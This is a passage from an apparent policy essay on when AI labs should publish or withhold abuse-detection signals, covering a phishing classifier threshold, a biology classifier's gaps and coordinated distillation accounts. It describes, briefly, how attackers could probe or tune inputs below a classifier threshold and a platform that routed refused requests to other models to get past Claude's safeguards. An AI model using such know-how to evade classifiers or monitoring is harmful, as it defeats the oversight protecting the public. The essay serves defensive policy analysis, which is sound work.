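The answers will often conflict, so a lab can't decide from the list alone. But the list can help it consider each signal separately instead of making one decision for the whole case. Guerrero-Saade already saw companies leave particular details out of public reports, such as victims' identities and leads for future investigations.

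### A classifier threshold

The payroll lab blocks emails that score 0.9 or more on its phishing classifier. Other labs cannot use this threshold, because their classifiers produce different scores, but fraudsters who knew it could rewrite each email until it scored below 0.9. They could also find the threshold by probing, but that would take time and use up accounts, so the lab should withhold it.

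One theoretical result seems to point the other way. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who arrive one after another and cannot see the current rule. These people respond to an average of earlier rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it, with γ between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor proportional to either 1/(1 − γ) or the number of different original cases that people can make look the same, depending on the situation. The value of 1/(1 − γ) rises from 10 when γ is 0.9 to 100 when it is 0.99, and mistakes increase with it because people with long memories respond to rules that no longer apply.

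The result does not show that the payroll lab should publish its threshold. Shao and colleagues assume that people know all the earlier rules, as university applicants may know past admission scores, but the payroll lab has never published a threshold. They also assume that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly once people had responded to it, but no score can separate a fraudster's email from an identical one from a real payroll office. Like the price of opacity, the result matters more for rules that honest customers deliberately try to meet, particularly if a lab changes them often.

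For such rules, partial disclosure can work better than full disclosure or none. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models a decision-maker who can announce a set of possible rules that includes the real one. People then weigh their chance of being accepted against the effort of changing their case.

In an invented example, a lab gives full access to accounts with a minimum of eight months of payment history. Access is worth 1 to each customer, and each extra month of history costs 0.2. An honest customer has seven months and a fraudster has four. Without any information about the minimum, both think every value from one to ten months is equally likely.

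| What the lab announces | Honest customer with 7 months | Fraudster with 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stays at 7, because one more month costs 0.2 and adds only 0.1 to the chance of access; rejected | Stays at 4 for the same reason; rejected |
| "The limit is 8 months" | Buys 1 month for 0.2; accepted | Buys 4 months for 0.8; accepted |
| "The limit is between 8 and 10 months" | Buys 3 months for 0.6 to be certain; accepted | Would need 6 months for 1.2 to be certain, and a cheaper gamble isn't worthwhile either; rejected |

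Only the range leads to the right decision about both. However, the honest customer pays for two unnecessary months, and a group with many accounts could find the exact limit by testing eight, nine and ten months. Cohen and colleagues also assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs, and prove that finding the best announcement is computationally hard in general. A lab can still use the basic idea by telling customers which facts count in their favour and giving only a rough standard.

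### The scope of a biology classifier

When Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifier lets through much expert work on new toxins, it informed policymakers but also revealed a weakness. The most capable users would probably have found that weakness soon anyway. Anthropic describes a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer used more permissive models from other companies for requests that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if a forbidden prompt reached Claude. Somebody who can write such a test already has a good idea of what the classifier blocks.

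The possible harm is much greater than in the payroll case, so the lab should first make sure another safeguard covers the gap. Anthropic argues that labs need to verify users and their institutions and keep enough data to notice misuse. If those measures are in place, publishing the broad scope seems justified. Otherwise, the lab could inform regulators and other labs first and publish once it has added the missing measures.

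A description of what a classifier covers should not include examples that show how to get a request past it. Anthropic comes close to giving one when it explains why its classifiers did not block a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Such an explanation can help other labs improve their classifiers, but the public can understand the classifiers' limits without it.

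### A distillation signal

If a lab discovers that thousands of accounts harvesting its model's outputs share payment methods and work in coordinated shifts, other labs can probably use that signal too. Anthropic found that some of the accounts serving Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up an access service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A signal that identifies one such service could therefore expose several campaigns at more than one lab.

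The companies behind these campaigns have money and skilled staff, and they adapt quickly. The signal therefore resembles the second pattern in the model, and restricted sharing is the obvious choice. The lab should send the details to competing labs that can search for the same accounts. It can publish the number of accounts, the scale of the harvesting and a general description of the methods.

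That leaves the public with little evidence for a serious accusation unless another lab or an auditor confirms it. The lab could also publish signals that no longer work, such as details of a payment service the harvesters have abandoned. If it cannot offer any of these, it should describe the attribution more cautiously.

A weakness in the model's interface is more like a software flaw, so the lab should warn other labs, fix the weakness and then publish it. Secrecy does little good once several attackers know the method, and DeepSeek and Moonshot used the same one to recover Claude's hidden reasoning.

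### When a lab judges its own secrecy

A lab that makes these decisions alone will probably withhold too much. It loses its own catches when a signal stops working, while other defenders lose the catches they could have made with a signal it withholds. A lab that ignored those defenders would set *w* to zero and withhold every signal whose life would be shortened at all by publishing.

Even a lab that gives some weight to other defenders' catches can choose badly. Sharing the second pattern raises the total catch from 2,000 to 4,200, but a lab that values other defenders' catches a quarter as much as its own would value sharing at 1,950 and keep the pattern secret.

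Secrecy can also hide poor work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that describing classifiers and monitoring could expose weaknesses, but says developers may also be reluctant to publish test results that make their safeguards look inadequate. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies often disclose which safeguards they use, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well these worked. Attackers would usually learn much less from an overall success rate than from a detection rule. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some other information, but the index found that both still disclosed enough about their security practices to earn a point for them.

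Labs also have reasons to publish too much. A dramatic case attracts attention, and Guerrero-Saade describes security companies using public reports to win customers. A lab may therefore reveal too much about an impressive investigation while saying little about its mistakes, so a general preference for openness would not correct its judgement.

One remedy is to take the decision away from the detection team. The U.S. government wants its own process for software flaws to be "led outside any single agency", and a lab could similarly let its safety board make the final decision. But the board is part of the lab and may also want to avoid embarrassment.

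A regulator could ask labs for a confidential report on the signals they withhold. It would then notice if a lab quietly began to treat every account pattern as too sensitive to share. The U.S. Congress has a similar requirement for software flaws. It requires an annual classified report on how the government handles them, and notice within 30 days when an intelligence agency significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit for review.

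Guerrero-Saade proposes three ways to check findings that a company does not publish. The weakest is a certificate from a trusted organisation, which mostly confirms the company's existing reputation. In a stronger check, an independent team receives only the material that started the investigation and reaches its own conclusions. In the payroll case, the team might get the email provider's list of addresses and access to the lab's records, but not the lab's explanation of which accounts belonged together.

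The third is an escrow system, in which several companies deposit encoded findings that a computer can compare without revealing them. This could show that three labs had independently found the same domain. It would work less well for the card pattern, because each lab might describe it differently. Even matching entries could repeat a shared mistake.

A lab can also test its judgement against what later happens. Whenever it withholds a signal, it should record how long it expects the secret to last and how many catches it expects to make. If the payroll lab predicted 200 days for the card pattern and the pattern stopped working after 60, the lab overestimated the value of secrecy. One wrong prediction proves little, but if most of the predicted times are too long, the lab should shorten its estimates and share more. An auditor could review the entries for expired signals without seeing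 any that still work.
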